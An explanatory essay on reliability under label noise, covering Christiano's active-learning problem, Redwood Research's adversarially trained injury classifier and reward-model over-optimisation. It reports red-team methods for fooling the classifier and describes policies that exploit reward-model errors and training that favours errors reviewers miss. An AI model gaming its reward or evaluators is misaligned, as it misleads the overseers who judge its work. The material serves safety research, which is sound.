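Tolerating wrong labels on average is not enough when a few mistakes can do serious harm. A model can be right 99.99% of the time and still fail on the cases where mistakes are harmful, because its training data contain few such cases and may contain far more wrong labels. Choosing which examples people label can reduce this problem. Optimising a model against learned ratings makes it worse, because this favours answers whose learned ratings are too high.

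### When wrong labels outnumber dangerous cases

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, and labellers err on 2% of messages, whatever the messages contain. A million random messages include 100 dangerous ones, of which labellers mark 98 as dangerous. They also mark 19,998 of the 999,900 safe messages as dangerous, so only about 0.5% of the messages labelled dangerous are dangerous.

The errors can still cancel if the model learns to distinguish dangerous messages as a group, since 98% of them are labelled "dangerous", compared with 2% of other messages. But the model has to learn this from 98 correct "dangerous" labels scattered among 20,000 wrong ones. If it fails, average accuracy will barely show it, because a model that labels every message safe is 99.99% accurate.

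Testing the filter is just as difficult. With these labels, a perfect filter would appear to miss 99.5% of the dangerous messages. Even with perfect labels, a filter would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous messages without a miss before a team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The team would have to label about 30 million random messages to find that many dangerous ones.

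Suppose active selection raises the share of dangerous messages to 10%. Out of 1,000 selected messages, the same labellers correctly mark 98 as dangerous and wrongly mark 18. About 84% of the messages they mark as dangerous are now dangerous, because there are far fewer safe messages for each dangerous one. Selected messages may be harder to judge, but even if the error rate on them rose to 20%, the 84% would fall to 31%, about 60 times the figure for the random sample.

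Rechecking has a similar effect. If a second labeller independently checks the 20,096 messages marked dangerous in the random sample, about 19% of those marked dangerous both times are actually dangerous. A third check of those messages raises the share to 92%. The two extra checks take about 20,600 labels, far fewer than relabelling all one million messages.

Selection depends on some signal, such as a model's scores or a list of suspicious words, so it mostly finds the kinds of danger that the model can already partly detect or its developers already partly recognise.

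### Christiano's active-learning problem

Paul Christiano posed a problem about finding errors that nobody suspects. Each day, a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer only one of them. A day goes well only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. The system has to choose which question the human answers each day so that as few days as possible go badly. If each prediction independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unacceptable, only 37% of days would go well.

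Christiano measures predictions by log loss, the cross-entropy used earlier, in bits. This allows for randomness in human answers. Suppose a person would call a certain remark harmful 70% of the time. A perfect predictor still loses 0.88 bits per answer on average, while one that gives "harmful" a probability of 90% loses 1.10 bits. The second predictor's excess loss is only the difference, 0.22 bits, which leaves out the loss due to the person's inconsistency. But since the aim is to predict the human's answers, a predictor that copies a mistake the human always makes also counts as good.

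The problem assumes that a good predictor exists and that, over any sequence of answers, the learner loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor. A learner that averages many hypotheses meets this condition if it initially gives the good predictor a weight of at least 1/1,024, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. A day can go badly only if the learner's expected loss over all the day's questions exceeds the good predictor's by at least 1 bit.

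If the learner picks its question at random, it encounters on average only 1/100,000 of that excess loss on a bad day. It can therefore have up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years' worth, before it uses up the 10 bits.

Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, though he doesn't offer a proof. In the worst case, there are about 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses, and each gives an unusual answer to a different question. A human answer to one of those questions can rule out only one hypothesis. He says he would welcome any limit on bad days that doesn't grow with the number of questions.

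A learner that can list its hypotheses can roughly achieve this limit by asking questions on which they disagree. Suppose it has 1,000 hypotheses, one of them good, and each gives a definite answer to every question. Each day, the learner searches the 100,000 questions for one on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, and asks the human that question. The answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so this can happen on at most 999 days. On any other day, all the remaining hypotheses agree with the good one, so every prediction is acceptable. If human answers vary, the learner lowers a hypothesis's weight instead of eliminating it.

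A neural network provides no such list. Developers can train several networks and compare them, but the networks may all make the same mistake. Developers can also have the predictor generate questions on which it predicts a large loss for itself, but a large loss may mean only that human answers to that question vary. The relevant measure is how much worse the learner does than the good predictor, and the learner has no access to the good predictor for comparison. Christiano writes that none of the standard rules for active learning seems to work in the worst case, and that the problem may be impossible to solve without further assumptions.

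He is also interested in a harder version, in which a question leads to sub-questions. To estimate how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits, for example, a person might ask the system how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11, and so on. One bad prediction deep in this tree can spoil the final answer. The number of possible questions is so large that a limit that grows with it is useless.

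Even 1,000 bad days would be too many if a single bad prediction could do irreversible harm. Christiano thought it was more urgent to deal with errors that persist because nobody ever checks the situations where they occur. He hoped the same techniques might eventually generate dangerous questions for testing before real ones arrived.

### Mixtures of good and bad predictors

Searching for disagreement carries a risk of its own if some predictors are malicious. Such a predictor could disagree on a bizarre question designed to harm or manipulate the person who reads it, and the learner would then put that question to the human. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes using only questions that arise naturally. For each incoming question, the system does the following:

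1. It compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they agree closely, it gives their shared answer.
3. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, gives the human's answer and updates every predictor's score.

A bad predictor may predict well until a particular question comes up, but it cannot produce that question itself. The system also has the human settle each disagreement before it answers, so it can learn without first making a bad prediction. This requires a human to be available whenever the predictors disagree, whereas Christiano's problem allows only one human answer a day. The proposal suggests predicting which disputed questions will come up and asking the human about them in advance. The search for these questions would be too weak to find any that a bad predictor had planted. The proposal's author hoped to prove that the human would have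 to answer only a modest number of questions, but had not done so.

### Training a classifier for very high reliability

Christiano also suggested an experiment on rare failures, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, ran it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a program that adds one sentence to a story, and a classifier meant to block any sentence in which someone gets hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions by an AI system. The team wanted the classifier to miss almost no injuries, even when people tried to fool it.

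Only 2.4% of random continuations contained an injury, so the team looked for passages more likely to lead to one. It chose them with rules, such as requiring "sliced" and a weapon but no food, and had labellers judge a newly generated continuation of each. After training a first classifier, the team used three methods to collect examples that fooled it.

| Source of training examples | Number | Share labelled injurious |
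|---|---|---|
| Stories chosen for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Examples that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases of those by the language model GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Injurious examples that contractors rewrote with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors could submit an example once the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of being injurious, if they still thought it was. Other people then labelled it.

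The team handled label errors cautiously. Labellers could answer "unsure", which counted as injurious in training, and unresolved ties went to the more injurious label. Unequal error rates shift the decision boundary, which the team wanted here. Labellers also had to match the staff's answers on ten test cases, and the staff audited some of their later work. Most training examples got only one label, but every example in the test set got two, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements.

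Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the random test examples and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. If they erred independently, each mislabelled about 0.2% of the random examples and 5.4% of the adversarial ones, so the examples that fooled the classifier were also much harder for people. With only one label per example, even a 0.2% error rate would have ruined the test. Random errors at that rate would have marked about 190 harmless examples as injurious. The classifier would have accepted about three quarters of these, and some 140 correct decisions would have been counted as misses.

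With the checked labels, the first classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries because it blocked any sentence it considered more than about 0.2% likely to describe one. This also blocked a quarter of the harmless sentences. People still rated the filtered stories almost as highly as the unfiltered ones, since a story can continue in many ways. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler said that such strictness would probably reduce quality more on tasks with fewer good answers.

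Adding all three kinds of adversarial example doubled the time contractors using the tool needed to fool the classifier, from 13 minutes to 26. But the final classifier also missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, too few misses for the test to detect a modest improvement. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 2 in 100,000 of the filtered story continuations still contained an injury. At that rate, nearly nine days in ten would be bad by the standard of Christiano's problem.

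The team later judged its own results more harshly. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that a researcher needed about 40 minutes to write a passage that the classifier gave only a 0.10% chance of being injurious, even though a man's eyes explode in it and he dies. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, because the team had asked them to push the score as low as possible. Many contractors also repeated a few tricks, and the team had retrained the model only once while they used the tool. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new tricks.

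Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury. He would now train against a wide definition of catastrophe and test against a narrower one, to leave a safety margin and keep ambiguous cases out of the test. The team had also tried having people label the examples on which several classifiers disagreed. This made better use of the labels, but the team thought the gain was too small to include in the paper.

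### Why optimisation undermines averaging

Rare errors become common when training rewards them. In reinforcement learning, random errors drawn anew for each reward largely average out, but a reward model gives the same answer the same wrong score every time. A policy trained on those scores therefore moves towards the answers the reward model overrates.

Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores every answer correctly, except that it adds 10 points to 1 answer in 10,000, regardless of quality. Its average error is only 0.001 points. Best-of-n, a simple way to optimise against this model, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

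| Number of answers, n | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average true quality of the chosen answer | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 1.5 | 4.4 |

A little optimisation helps, but beyond a certain point the chosen answer gets worse while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

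Random label noise can cause rare mistakes in a reward model when data are scarce. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and raters judge some kinds of answer only twice, both labels will be wrong for about 4% of those kinds. These errors hardly affect the reward model's average accuracy, but a policy that tries many kinds of answer is likely to find them. More labels would correct these errors, but not the ones that raters share.

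### Over-optimisation in experiments

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise text and varied the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The over-optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model evidently scored too highly.

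Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this more systematically in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised policies against these, and scored the results with the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined.

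Larger reward models gave better results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that policy size made little difference in these experiments, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. It also cites a later finding that, with methods such as DPO, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much additional comparisons help. In their theory, each answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the KL divergence K sets a separate limit. Together, these give

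gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. The best achievable gain grows at about the same rate as this limit, so adding data brings rapidly diminishing returns. If we ignore p and the constants, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The limit also implies that developers should let K grow only in proportion to log(pM), because a policy that moves further risks over-optimisation.

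To test this, the team trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation. This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse.

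The slow growth continued when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser. The theory likewise predicts that random noise affects the constants but not the rate of growth. But the noise was concentrated on pairs with similar gold scores, where a wrong choice matters least. The team also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the model had no systematic errors by definition.

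Combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists such ensembles as a practical remedy. If two reward models each independently overrate a random 1 in 10,000 answers, using the lower of their two scores leaves only 1 answer in 100 million overrated. If both models overrate the same answers, using the lower score leaves just as many overrated.

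### Can fresh labels keep up?

Some alignment researchers reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy currently gives, not every possible answer. If people regularly label those answers, they will see any errors the policy has begun to exploit, and retraining the reward model on their labels will correct them.

The table above supports this reply. A random sample of 10,000 answers contains about one that the reward model overrates. But a policy that picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 answers almost always picks an overrated one, so the first person to check its output would see the problem. Optimisation works like active selection here, because it brings rare errors to the people who can correct them.

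Researchers disagree about how many labels this takes. A few rounds may be enough if the reward model generalises from each correction, but if people have to correct almost every flaw separately, the policy may find new flaws faster than they can label them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains. Redwood's classifier also remained easy to fool after several rounds of correction.

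Critics add that new labels arrive only after training has rewarded the bad behaviour. Later training might remove that behaviour or make it harder to detect. One suggested safeguard is to return the policy to its last saved version after each correction and repeat the training with the improved reward model. The policy then keeps nothing it learned from the faulty rewards, but training takes longer.

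Fresh labels can't correct errors that people don't notice. Suppose a policy makes equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes every error they catch, 90% of the remaining errors are subtle. The policy may then make more subtle errors, because reviewers reward answers that look right. Tests that rely on people's ratings, like those of Stiennon and colleagues, would not reveal the decline.

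*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), applies this argument to AI systems that do alignment research. It argues that training for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, so approval is poor evidence that work is correct on tasks that people judge badly. The paper supports this mostly by reasoning, and acknowledges that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch. In most fields, later experiments expose the mistakes that reviewers miss, but in alignment research, people might discover such a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system that they had judged safe based on the research.
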